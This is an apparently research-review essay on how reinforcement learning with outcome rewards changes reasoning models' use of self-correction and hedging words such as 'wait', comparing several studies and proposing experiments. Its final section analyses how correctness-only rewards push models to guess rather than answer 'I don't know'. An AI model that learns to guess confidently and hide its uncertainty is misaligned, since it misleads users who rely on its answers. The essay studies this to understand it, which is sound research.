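The released OLMo-3 run might suggest that RL always multiplies a word that the pretrained model uses. Kou and colleagues tested this by training the same pretrained model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, once without a KL penalty and once with a small one (a weight of 0.001). The figures give the rate at step 400 as a multiple of the starting rate:

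| Run | All responses | Finished responses |
|---|---|---|
| Released OLMo-3 RL-Zero | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Kou's GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Kou's GRPO, small KL penalty | 0.97 | 1.13 |

Without the penalty, the word became slightly rarer by one measure and stayed about the same by the other. With the penalty, one measure showed an increase and the other did not, and the outcome was undetermined under the team's preregistered criteria.

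So neither the starting model nor the use of outcome rewards determines what happens to the word. But the comparison covers only 400 steps, and most of the increase in the released run came later, which means a longer run of Kou's recipe might have ended differently.

### Seeding the word and then removing it

Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways at once. For a more direct test, Kou and colleagues started with a model that lacked the word "wait", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. Next, they trained it for 400 steps of RL with GRPO, which they had predicted would amplify the word.

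Instead the word disappeared, with no occurrences in 3,066,514 tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. In a version seeded with only 64 traces, its frequency fell from 1.60 per 1,000 tokens to 2 occurrences in about 2.5 million.

The length limit could explain why RL removed "wait". Responses could run to 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached that limit and so earned no reward. GRPO therefore made every token in an unfinished rollout less likely, including each "wait". If long rollouts contained more of these words, RL could have removed them just by favouring short answers. Average length did fall, from 2,466 tokens to 767.

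Some of the original data already count against this explanation. The version seeded with 64 traces hit the limit much less often (18.5% of responses) and lost the word anyway. But the best evidence is a control run that raised the limit to 8,192 tokens:

| Control run with the 8,192-token limit | After fine-tuning | After 400 RL steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, finished responses | 7.45 | below 0.01 |
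| Responses cut off | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| Accuracy | 43.9% | 68.2% |

The share of cut-off responses fell by less than five percentage points, but in the responses that finished, the word's rate fell to 0.0003 times its starting value. Before the run, the team had decided to treat a ratio below 0.2 as a penalty on the word itself and a ratio above 0.5 as an effect of length.

The control rules out the tight limit as the main cause. "A penalty on the word itself" is a stronger claim than the results require, since no part of the reward refers to the word. GRPO may have suppressed "wait" because rollouts that used it often failed more for some other reason, and almost a quarter of the fine-tuned model's responses still reached the higher limit.

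Another arm of the experiment suggests that part of the loss wasn't specific to "wait". When sentences in the seed traces began with the neutral "Next," instead, RL cut the rate of "Next," to 12% of its level after fine-tuning. RL therefore removed most uses of a newly learned opener even when it expressed no doubt, though it removed "wait" more thoroughly.

How deeply a model has learned "wait" may also affect whether RL removes it. Kou's GRPO recipe left 81% to 97% of the "waits" in OLMo-3, which had learned the word in mid-training, but none in the model that had learned it from 512 examples. The two models also differ in size and family, so depth of learning is only a plausible explanation. Testing it would require training the same model on several different numbers of traces containing "wait", all far above 512.

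### How far the results reach

The finding on origins is the better supported of the two. It rests on 18 runs with several recipes and holds under different thresholds and exclusion rules. Kou and colleagues formulated it only after seeing their first runs without the word, but they then registered a replication with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the finding held. Of the six hypotheses about what RL does to the word that they registered before the main experiments, three failed, one was inconclusive and two were not tested.

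The evidence that RL amplifies or erases these words is weaker. Each released series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, so a ratio of 1.17 or 0.94 could easily reflect variation between runs of the same recipe. The 2.5-fold rise in OLMo-3 and the complete loss in the seeded model are harder to attribute to chance.

All the RL runs trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics in English, using outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and Kou and colleagues mention a report of zero-RL at the trillion-parameter scale in which self-verification emerged during training. That report doesn't state how often its starting model wrote "wait", so we can't tell from it whether much larger models behave differently.

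The counts also cover only the word, so the 17 zero-RL models that almost never write it might still catch and fix their mistakes. Their results show that accuracy can rise a lot without the word, but not whether it can rise as much without self-correction.

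## Why do studies of the same starting model find opposite effects?

In 2026, two teams trained the same distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GRPO and reported opposite changes. Wang and colleagues write that GRPO "markedly suppresses self-correction behavior" on AIME 2025, while Kim and colleagues found that their ten uncertainty markers became slightly more common. Both teams rewarded only correct answers and left out the KL penalty, so the difference must come from some other part of the training, from how they counted, or from chance.

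GRPO was only the comparison run in both papers. Wang's team needed a baseline for its calibration training, and Kim's needed one for self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Neither team designed its GRPO run to study these words, and the two runs differ in many ways at once:

| | Wang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | GRPO-LEAD, roughly 7,700 | DAPO-Math-17k, about 14,000 |
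| Token limit in training | 8,000 | 20,480 |
| Training steps | 600, with 32 problems each | 100, with 256 problems each |
| Rollouts per problem | 6 | 8 |
| Temperature in training | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| KL penalty | none | none |
| Token limit in testing | 8,000 | 38,912 |
| Markers | 48 phrases in three categories | ten words, added together |
| Unit | per token | per response |
| Benchmark for the counts | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, where named |
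| Reported change | self-correction falls markedly | total rises slightly |

(The 7,700 is an estimate. Wang's team reports that 600 steps of 32 problems made about 2.5 passes through the data.)

The sizes of the two changes are hard to compare. Kim's team had GPT-5.4 count expressions of uncertainty and found that the average rose from 21.4 to 24.4 per response after GRPO, a 14% increase. The counts also varied more between responses, so a minority of very hesitant responses may account for much of the rise. Wang's team plots its counts without stating the numbers, and its text describes the size of the change only with the word "markedly".

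### Differences in counting

Kim's unit could make a flat rate per token look like a rise. GRPO also made that model's responses slightly longer, and if length grew by the same proportion as the number of markers, the rate per 1,000 tokens didn't change. But the choice of unit doesn't easily explain Wang's drop. If the number of self-corrections stayed the same, the traces would have to become much longer for the rate per token to fall, and a limit of 8,000 tokens leaves little room for that on AIME problems.

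Self-correction could also have fallen in Kim's study, as it did in Wang's, without lowering the combined total, if the model hedged more. But the increase in hedging would have to be large. Kim and colleagues tabulated eight of their ten markers in their analysis of self-distillation. "Wait", "hmm" and "actually", which Wang counts as self-correction, made up 57% of the occurrences. If those three fell by 30%, the other markers would have to rise by about 40% to keep the total steady.

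The choice of benchmark probably matters less. Kou and colleagues measured this same starting model before any further RL and found 6.04 occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens on AIME 2025 and 4.75 on AIME 2024. The baselines differ, but RL may still change both in the same direction, as it did in OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, where the rate rose by a factor of nearly 1.5 on each benchmark.

Higher accuracy alone would explain little of the drop Wang found. GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 29.3% to 37.3%. In Hwang and colleagues' data from a larger distilled model, "wait" appears more in wrong traces than in right ones, but at those rates the improvement would lower its average use by only about 4%.

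Kim's slight rise could therefore disappear if expressions of uncertainty were counted differently. Counting differences don't plausibly explain a marked fall in Wang's run, so the remaining explanation is the training itself.

### The token limit

The most obvious difference in training is the token limit, which was 8,000 in Wang's study. On the 100 difficult problems that Kim and colleagues selected, the starting model's traces averaged 13,054 tokens. Even the correct traces they collected for another experiment averaged about 12,000. Many attempts of this kind would hit Wang's limit before reaching an answer.

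The test scores also suggest that a tight limit on response length lowered the model's results in Wang's tests. Before any further RL, the model scored 39.8% on AIME 2024 in Wang's tests and 54.8% in Kim's, which allowed responses of up to 38,912 tokens. The gap was 8.6 points on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on MATH-500, whose easier problems need less working. Prompts and sampling settings may explain some of the difference, but a tight limit would make the gap smallest on the easiest set, as it was here.

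GRPO also had much more room to improve scores under the tight limit. It raised Wang's AIME 2024 score by 8.1 points, compared with 1.3 points in Kim's run. Wang's final score of 47.9% was still below the starting model's score in Kim's tests. A good part of what Wang's model learned may therefore have been to finish within the limit.

An invented group of four rollouts shows how this could affect self-correction. It assumes that an unfinished attempt counts as wrong:

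| Rollout | Full length | Self-corrections | Answer if allowed to finish | Advantage, limit 20,480 | Advantage, limit 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | few | right | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | 6,000 | few | wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| C | 12,000 | many | right | +1 | −0.58 |
| D | 14,000 | many | wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

With the higher token limit, one of the two hesitant rollouts makes hesitation more likely and the other makes it less likely. With the lower limit, both make it less likely, because C is cut off before it reaches its correct answer. GRPO then makes every "wait" in the first 8,000 tokens of C less likely.

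This could lower the rate per token only if self-corrections are denser in long attempts than in short ones, which seems to be true of closely related models. When Kou and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters before further RL, both wrote "wait" less often in finished responses than overall, so the rate must have been higher in unfinished ones. For the larger model, the rate was 2.79 per 1,000 tokens in finished responses and 3.77 overall.

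The token limit is therefore a plausible cause, but this is an inference, and two results count against it as the whole explanation. The more direct one is in Wang's paper, where the calibration-trained model had the same limit, problems and number of steps, yet largely kept the starting model's rate of self-correction per token. If the limit did suppress self-correction phrases, then either the extra reward counteracted it or the two runs differed by chance.

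The other is the length control in Kou's seeding experiment, where "wait" disappeared even after the team raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. But that model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned "wait" from short traces, so 8,192 tokens was more than enough for most of its answers. The same limit is tight for a distilled model that often needs 12,000. The control shows that a model can lose the word without a tight limit, but it is weak evidence of how much a tight limit adds to the loss.

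### Other differences in training

Differences in the training problems could have contributed to the opposite results. Wang's team used the GRPO-LEAD dataset, which comes from a project on concise reasoning, but trained with plain GRPO. If its problems were easier for the model than the other team's, short direct attempts would have succeeded more often and hesitation would have helped less. Neither team trained on the other's data, so the effects of the dataset and the token limit can't be separated.

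The difference in training steps is a weaker explanation than the raw counts suggest, which are 600 for Wang's run and 100 for Kim's. Kim's run used more rollouts, about 205,000 compared with about 115,000 for Wang's. Kim's team also split each batch of 256 problems into smaller batches of 64 or 128, which would give two to four updates per step, or 200 to 400 in total.

Two of Kim's settings may have favoured the markers. A sampling temperature of 1.0 produces more varied rollouts than 0.8, which gives GRPO more unlikely continuations to reinforce. Kim's team also raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. Markers tend to occur where the model's next-token probabilities are spread out, so both settings could favour them. Average token entropy, which measures this spread, rose from 0.378 to 0.401 in Kim's run.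 Wang's team doesn't report it.

The opposite effects could also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run. Kou measured finished responses from two other RL runs on related models, and "wait" became more frequent in both. DeepScaleR started from the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Light-R1 started from the one with 14 billion and ended at 3.21 uses per 1,000 tokens. Both results are closer to Kim's than to Wang's, so marked suppression looks like the less common outcome for this family of models, though four runs are too few to be confident.

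### Opposite changes within one study

Kim and colleagues also applied their GRPO recipe to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. With the mode on, it writes a long trace before answering. With it off, it answers much more directly. Including the distilled model, they have three starting points:

| Starting model | Markers before RL | Response length after GRPO | Markers after GRPO |
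|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | most | shorter | fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 180 per response | slightly longer | slightly more |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | fewest | much longer | more |

The two Qwen3 runs began with identical parameters and used the same training problems and algorithm. They differed only in mode, yet uncertainty markers became more common in one run and less common in the other. The same training setup can therefore have opposite effects on these words, and the direction can depend on how the model writes when a run begins.

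With thinking on, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 stayed largely stable while responses became shorter. Kim's team concludes that the model originally expressed more uncertainty than it needed to. Another possible explanation is the token limit. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode writes longer responses than the distilled model, so a limit of 20,480 tokens may have cut off many of its attempts, as the limit of 8,000 may have done in Wang's run.

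#### The number of training problems

Kim's team also varied the number of training problems. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B with thinking off, using 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. With more problems, responses were longer and final scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were higher. The team counted markers on AIME 2024 for the runs with 1, 64 and 512 problems, and GRPO tended to add more of them when the training set was larger.

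One proposed explanation is that a wider range of problems requires more kinds of reasoning, so it helps the model to express uncertainty and adapt. A model trained on a few familiar problems can learn to answer directly.

The run with one training problem may have gained fewer markers simply because it learned for a shorter time. Under GRPO, the model stops learning once it solves its only problem in every rollout, and this run did improve quickly and then level off. The team could separate the two explanations by comparing checkpoints after the same number of updates with nonzero advantages. Markers are also counted per response, so some of the increase reflects longer text.

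Problem diversity probably doesn't explain the conflict with Wang's result, because both teams trained on thousands of distinct problems, far above the range that Kim's team tested.

### Does RL move a model towards a useful amount of hesitation?

Kim's three starting points suggest that RL may adjust hesitation towards whatever amount earns the most reward. A model would then lose hesitation markers if it started above that amount and gain them if it started below, and the distilled model was already close to it. On this account, Wang's tight limit lowered the amount that earned the most reward, so the same distilled model had too many markers.

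The account fits both papers, but this is weak evidence for it, since the "right" amount is inferred from the direction in which each model moved. The account also can't mean that a task has one right amount for every model, because RL left two models at different levels on MATH-500. OLMo-3 ended its RL-Zero run with 84.9% accuracy and 12.7 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% and almost never wrote the word.

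A more defensible claim is that the useful amount of self-correction depends on the model, the problems and the token limit together. Writing "wait" helps a model that can turn a second look into a correct answer, provided it has enough tokens left to finish. But if a model never writes the word, training can't show whether it would help. This claim is weaker but still testable. It predicts that, for the same starting model and problems, a higher token limit should leave more self-correction after RL.

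### An experiment that would decide

A first step would need no new training. Kim's team has released checkpoints from its main runs, and Wang's team has published a collection of models. If that collection includes the GRPO model, anyone could sample both teams' models on the same problems with a long token limit and apply both word lists to the outputs. This would show how much of the conflict comes from how the teams count uncertainty markers. Kim's team also ran GRPO with a limit of 4,096 tokens but reports only the scores and response lengths, so counting the markers in that run's responses would also help.

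Finding which training difference causes the opposite effects would take a crossed experiment. Researchers would start every run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and train on either GRPO-LEAD or DAPO-Math-17k, with a limit of either 8,000 or 20,480 tokens. Using three random seeds for each of the four combinations would make 12 runs. Batch size, temperature, clipping and the number of updates would be the same in every run. A university group could run this experiment, since Wang and colleagues did all of theirs on one machine with four H100 processors.

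The tests should allow at least Kim's 38,912 tokens. They should report self-correction and hedging separately, per token and per response, for right, wrong and unfinished attempts. They should also report the share of training rollouts that reach the limit, because the length explanation depends on it.

If the limit is responsible, self-correction should fall in the 8,000-token runs on both datasets and hold steady in the others. If the training problems are responsible, the results should differ by dataset regardless of the limit. If self-correction fell only in the runs that combined GRPO-LEAD's problems with the 8,000-token limit, that would mean the problems and the limit act together. If it held steady in all 12 runs, the cause might be a setting that the experiment kept fixed, such as clipping or temperature. If runs that differ only in their random seed showed opposite effects, chance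 alone could explain the original conflict.

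## Why might rewarding only correct answers remove expressions of uncertainty?

If outcome-only training removes words like "wait" and "perhaps", the cause could be the way GRPO spreads the reward over a trace, the way RL narrows a model's choice of words, or pressure to keep traces short. Researchers have studied all three, though mostly without counting uncertainty markers, and no experiment has shown which of them caused the drop in Wang's run. (Admitted ignorance has a further reason to disappear, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.)

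### Shared credit

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a marker gains or loses probability along with the attempt that contains it. Take a group of eight rollouts, four of them correct, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. The push on a marker from one rollout is therefore the advantage times the share of tokens that are markers. Here are two invented groups:

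| | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 markers in 2,000 tokens (0.003) | 20 markers in 5,000 tokens (0.004) | −0.0005 |
| Group 2 | 12 markers in 3,000 tokens (0.004) | 9 markers in 4,500 tokens (0.002) | +0.001 |

For group 1 the sum is (4 × 0.003 − 4 × 0.004) / 8 = −0.0005, and for group 2 it is (4 × 0.004 − 4 × 0.002) / 8 = 0.001. The same rule pushes markers down in group 1, where they are denser in failed attempts, and up in group 2, where they are denser in successful ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, criticize GRPO and its extensions for treating all tokens in a response alike, whether they belong to a recalled fact or an inference.

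This tally leaves out what the model could have written instead of the marker. Suppose a trace has already gone wrong, and the model reaches the right answer in 20% of attempts if it writes "Wait" at this point and in 5% if it carries on. Most attempts fail either way, so the average advantage is −0.6 after "Wait" and −0.9 after carrying on. GRPO lowers the probability of both, but lowers that of carrying on more. Because the probabilities at each point must add up to one, "Wait" becomes more likely here on average, even though most attempts that contain it fail.

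Hwang and colleagues' finding that "Wait" is more probable in wrong traces than in right ones therefore doesn't imply that GRPO will remove it. The word may be more common in wrong traces because models write it when their reasoning has gone wrong, just as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't.

The comparison with alternatives holds only on average, though, and training uses small samples. Long traces almost never repeat word for word, so a group of eight usually contains only one continuation from any given point, and a few unlucky failures can make a useful "wait" less likely. The model also uses the same parameters in every context, so updates that discourage pointless rechecks can discourage useful ones too. Clipping and the KL penalty, which the tally also ignores, limit how much training can change these probabilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science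 of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and applying it to these markers would be more reliable than a tally.

Kou and colleagues used shared credit to predict the opposite result. Before their main experiments, they argued that RL would reinforce "wait" wherever it occurred in successful traces, because it sometimes leads to a useful recheck, and that the word would then spread to places with no error to catch. They also considered that noisy credit might reinforce phrases that do nothing. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's 1948 work, in which pigeons fed regardless of what they did developed rituals. If noisy credit has this effect, larger groups should produce fewer such phrases, because they make the advantages less noisy, but the team didn't test this.

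Shared credit can also directly help models learn to correct themselves, because a single reward for the whole trace can reinforce a failed first attempt that sets up a successful second one. *Learning to Correct* (2026) trains models that make several attempts at a problem within one trace, and compares a single reward with separate scores for each attempt. On a shortest-path task, models learned more slowly with separate scores, apparently because this penalized early failures too heavily. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to later attempts, did best.

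#### The seeded model again

The clearest removal of "wait" so far is in Kou's seeded model, and the tally doesn't explain it well. Before the control run with the 8,192-token limit, the team sampled the fine-tuned model under the same limit. The model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens in finished responses and 6.82 times overall, so the word must have been rarer in the cut-off responses. Cut-offs therefore probably didn't turn the tally against the word.

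How well "Wait," worked compared with other sentence openers may have mattered more. While "wait" disappeared from the original seeded run, "Next," became 4.83 times as frequent. If "Wait," led to new errors or endless loops more often than a plainer opener, GRPO would favour the plainer one. This is plausible because about a fifth of the sampled responses were loops, but Kou's team didn't measure whether "Wait," caused them. A direct test would cut traces just before the word, have the model continue with and without it, and compare how often each version ends in the right answer.

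### The loss of unlikely words

A model's entropy at a given point in a trace is the spread of its next-token probabilities. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, give the standard definition:

entropy = −Σ p × log p, summed over all possible next tokens

During RL, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities often falls sharply, which researchers call entropy collapse. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% chance, and 0.06 when the split is 99% and 1%. Tokens from successful rollouts become more likely, so the model samples them more often and GRPO reinforces them again. The attempts at each problem become more alike, leaving GRPO little to compare, and accuracy levels off or drops.

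This process can remove a word that does no harm. Suppose the model would write "perhaps" 2% of the time at some point in a solution. In 85% of groups of eight rollouts, none would contain the word there, so GRPO could change its probability only indirectly, by making something else more or less likely. When the word did appear, it would usually be in a single rollout, and GRPO would directly raise or lower its probability depending on whether that one answer was right. Once the probability is close to zero, the model stops sampling the word, so GRPO can no longer reinforce it directly.

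Deng's team found signs of such narrowing in Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which its developers trained with RL from the same distilled model that Wang's and Kim's teams used. The researchers counted how many tokens it takes to cover 95% of the probability at each step. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had raised this number well above the pretrained model's, but after RL it was no higher than the pretrained model's. The RL model's answers to 60 AIME problems were also less varied, and with up to 640 attempts per problem, the number it solved at least once was no higher than the distilled model's.

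But entropy doesn't always fall. In Kim's run from the same distilled model, entropy and the number of uncertainty markers both rose slightly. This fits the idea that the two move together, but it is only one case.

#### What Huang and colleagues found

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on unlikely words. They trained the pretrained models Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and recorded the probability each model assigned to every token it sampled. They focused on "wait", "perhaps", "but", "alternatively" and "however", which they call reasoning sparks because these words can open a new line of reasoning.

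GRPO largely eliminated the low-probability uses of all five words, including "wait". In samples from step 256, the remaining uses were mostly in places where the model gave the word a high probability and the entropy was low.

A model could say "wait" as often as before, or more often, even as the word changed from an occasional departure to a fixed habit. The repeated "Wait, wait" in OLMo-3's RL run may be an example, although Kou's team didn't measure token probabilities.

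The word "wait" may even have become more common during Huang's 14-billion-parameter run. Kou and colleagues found that the same pretrained model produced at most 0.03 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, but the word was so frequent in Huang's training samples that the team plotted only one in every 20 occurrences. The comparison is loose because the two teams may have used different prompts. If it holds, this run would be another exception to Kou's finding that zero-RL rarely introduces the word.

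#### A remedy for lost words

Huang's team tried to prevent entropy collapse by rewarding entropy itself. They found that this mostly raised the probability of irrelevant tokens, such as "cost" and "fine" in the middle of a derivation, and that training collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

Their own method, Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg), protects only unlikely tokens that still look plausible. It first discards every token whose probability is below 2% of the most likely token's, then scales up the rest so that they add to 100%. In this invented case, the cutoff is 2% of 80%, or 1.6%:

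| Next token | Model's probability | After filtering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "So" | 80% | 84.2% |
| "Then" | 12% | 12.6% |
| "Wait" | 3% | 3.2% |
| "cost", "fine" and others, each below 1% | 5% | 0% |

A KL penalty then pulls the model towards the rescaled probabilities. It applies only if the sampled token survived the filter, was among the least likely 1% of tokens in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), and came from a rollout with a negative advantage. So if the model samples "Wait" in a failed attempt, the penalty partly offsets the update that makes the word less likely, but it doesn't change updates from successful attempts.

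Applying the penalty to successful rollouts still beat plain GRPO, but the model learned more slowly. The paper's explanation is that valuable unlikely tokens are far more common in failed attempts, so protecting them in successful ones adds little. Without the filter, training collapsed.

Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-14B-Base, 2.66 points above the next-best method and 2.74 above GRPO under the same conditions. With Qwen2.5-32B, its lead over the next-best method was only about one point (52.54% against 51.49%), and in a variant that updates the model several times on each batch of rollouts, Lp-Reg was slightly behind two other methods. These figures use each method's best score at any point in training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate.

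Huang's team also reports that the five words consistently made up a larger share of the text under Lp-Reg than under GRPO, so Lp-Reg seems to preserve them. But the accuracy gain isn't evidence that the words themselves help, because Lp-Reg protects any unlikely token that passes the filter. In one of the team's example traces, the protected tokens included "Then" as well as "Wait".

#### Where hesitation sits, and what holds it in place

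Huang and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor guide to which tokens need protection. In the first step of training on Qwen3-14B-Base, the highest-entropy positions mostly held formatting and routine terms like "sqrt" and "times", while "Wait" and "Perhaps" were among the least likely tokens. But Liu and colleagues report that most high-entropy tokens in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters were reasoning words.

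The difference may come from the starting models. A distilled model has learned many places where "wait" is one of several reasonable continuations, whereas a pretrained model may give the word a small probability nearly everywhere. If so, a method that protects high-entropy tokens could preserve hesitation in a distilled model but not in a pretrained one.

Liu's method, Archer, divides the tokens of each response by entropy. High-entropy tokens get wider clipping limits and a weaker KL penalty, so their probabilities can move further from those of the starting model. This lets the probability of "wait" rise faster when it appears in successful rollouts and fall faster when it appears in failed ones, without favouring hesitation as such.

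In the same study, training collapsed without the KL penalty, while a uniform penalty on all tokens slowed learning. Kou's comparison on OLMo-3 is the best evidence of how the penalty affects an uncertainty marker. There, "wait" kept more of its starting rate with a small penalty than with none. The uncertainty intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only the variation from sampling responses, and each setting had only one training run.

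### Pressure on length

A token limit is the simplest form of length pressure, and it may have mattered in Wang's run. But the original GRPO affects long rollouts even when every rollout finishes within the limit, because it divides each rollout's contribution to the loss by its length.

Suppose that writing "wait" at some point doubles the length of the rollout from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 but doesn't change the chance of a correct answer. In a group where half of the rollouts are correct, the average push per token is:

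| Chance of success from this point | Average advantage | Push if the model writes "wait" | Push if it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.0002 | +0.0004 | "wait" becomes less likely |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.0002 | −0.0004 | "wait" becomes more likely |

Extra length dilutes both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, so GRPO favours shorter traces when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong. A model could therefore lose its needless rechecks on easy problems while learning to hesitate for longer on problems it can't solve. Weighting all tokens equally, as DAPO does, removes this effect. The example is only arithmetic, and it assumes that "wait" changes only the length.

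#### Explicit length penalties

Many developers also add a length penalty to the reward, usually to save computation. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several versions. Some penalize long responses less, so that the model can still reason at length on hard problems. Others adjust the penalty based on the model's current accuracy, or specify a particular length in the prompt.

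*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) penalizes length only in correct rollouts, comparing each with the shortest correct rollout for the same problem. This avoids rewarding a short wrong answer over a long right one. The penalty still discourages every recheck that lengthens a correct solution, including one that would have caught an error if there had been one.

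Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct and the penalty takes 0.01 off the reward of the two longer ones. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 for the short rollouts and −1 for the long ones. The model would have learned nothing from this group without the penalty. The penalty makes GRPO push down the probability of every token in a long correct rollout as strongly as it would for a wrong answer in a group that is half correct.

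On easy problems, then, GRPO can end up comparing traces only by length. Kang and colleagues found that most rechecks leave the answer unchanged, so shortening correct traces should remove many rechecks, along with the words that introduce them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would make this happen faster than the size of the length penalty suggests.

#### What happens to the words

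There is little evidence on how a length penalty alone affects uncertainty markers. Kou and colleagues planned to vary such a penalty on a model that already wrote "wait", but didn't run the experiment. Most available studies penalize these markers directly.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts reflection keywords and reduces the reward based on that count and the problem's difficulty. It adds a separate length penalty because a model can be verbose without reflecting. Because the method combines the two penalties, a drop in reflection wouldn't show the effect of the length penalty alone.

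The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives counts for a similar penalty. The developers wanted to stop a model's ordinary answers from containing the kind of thinking aloud that belongs in a trace. They reduced the reward for correct rollouts that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", in three steps of increasing severity. Near the end of training, the mathematics rollouts compared as follows:

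| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger words per rollout | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Trigger words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The number of penalized words per rollout fell by 92%, but their rate per character fell by only 72%. Dividing the count by the rate suggests that the average response shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The penalty on these words therefore coincided with much shorter responses, and a penalty on length would likewise be expected to reduce the number of these words.

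These results show that RL can easily suppress the words when the reward depends on them, but not that an outcome reward does the same. The developers also exempted mathematics and reasoning responses written in the model's thinking mode, where they consider such words a legitimate part of the output.

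## Does RL make models less willing to admit that they do not know?

Unlike "wait" and "maybe", "I don't know" can be a model's final answer, which is the part of a rollout that an outcome reward scores. A model can write "wait" ten times and still get the full reward, but it gets no reward for answering "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. RL on correctness alone should therefore discourage abstention, and it did in the most direct experiment. The size of the effect depends on the training questions and the reward, and changing either can reverse it.

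### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests reward guessing over abstaining when they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The same holds for any guess with some chance of being right. They mainly criticize benchmarks, and found that nine of the ten popular ones they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the argument to post-training. The argument fits RLVR well because an outcome reward is the same kind of score.

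A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c):

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule, but start from the threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want benchmark instructions to state the threshold, which is how confident a model should be before it answers.

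GRPO can favor guessing over abstaining without calculating the odds that a guess is right. Suppose only correct answers are rewarded, and of eight rollouts, four abstain and four guess, with one guess correct. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so guessing averages +0.38 and abstaining −0.38. If none of the guesses is right, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The pressure against "I don't know" therefore comes from problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model also stops abstaining on impossible questions, the habit of guessing must have spread from the solvable ones.

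### Refusal rates before and after RL

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested whether RL makes models less willing to admit that they do not know. They trained two plain pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two that could already follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a forerunner of GRPO that estimates expected reward with a second network instead of a group of rollouts.

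They then measured how often each model answered "I don't know" to three sets of unanswerable questions:

- UMWP: 600 mathematical word problems.
- SelfAware: 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?"
- SUM: 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition.

Refusal rates fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 0.30 to 0.08 on the word problems, a drop of 73%. The other starting rates appear only in a chart, but the paper describes them as modest, averaging between 0 and 0.2. The models therefore rarely abstained even before RL, and training removed most of those refusals, leaving nearly all the rates below 0.1.

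The measure counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing and then boxed something else scored as a failure. Some of the drop could come from a change in how models format a refusal, although the prompt told them which phrase to use.

### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues also ran the same training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell below gives the result after ordinary RL and then the result with the replacement:

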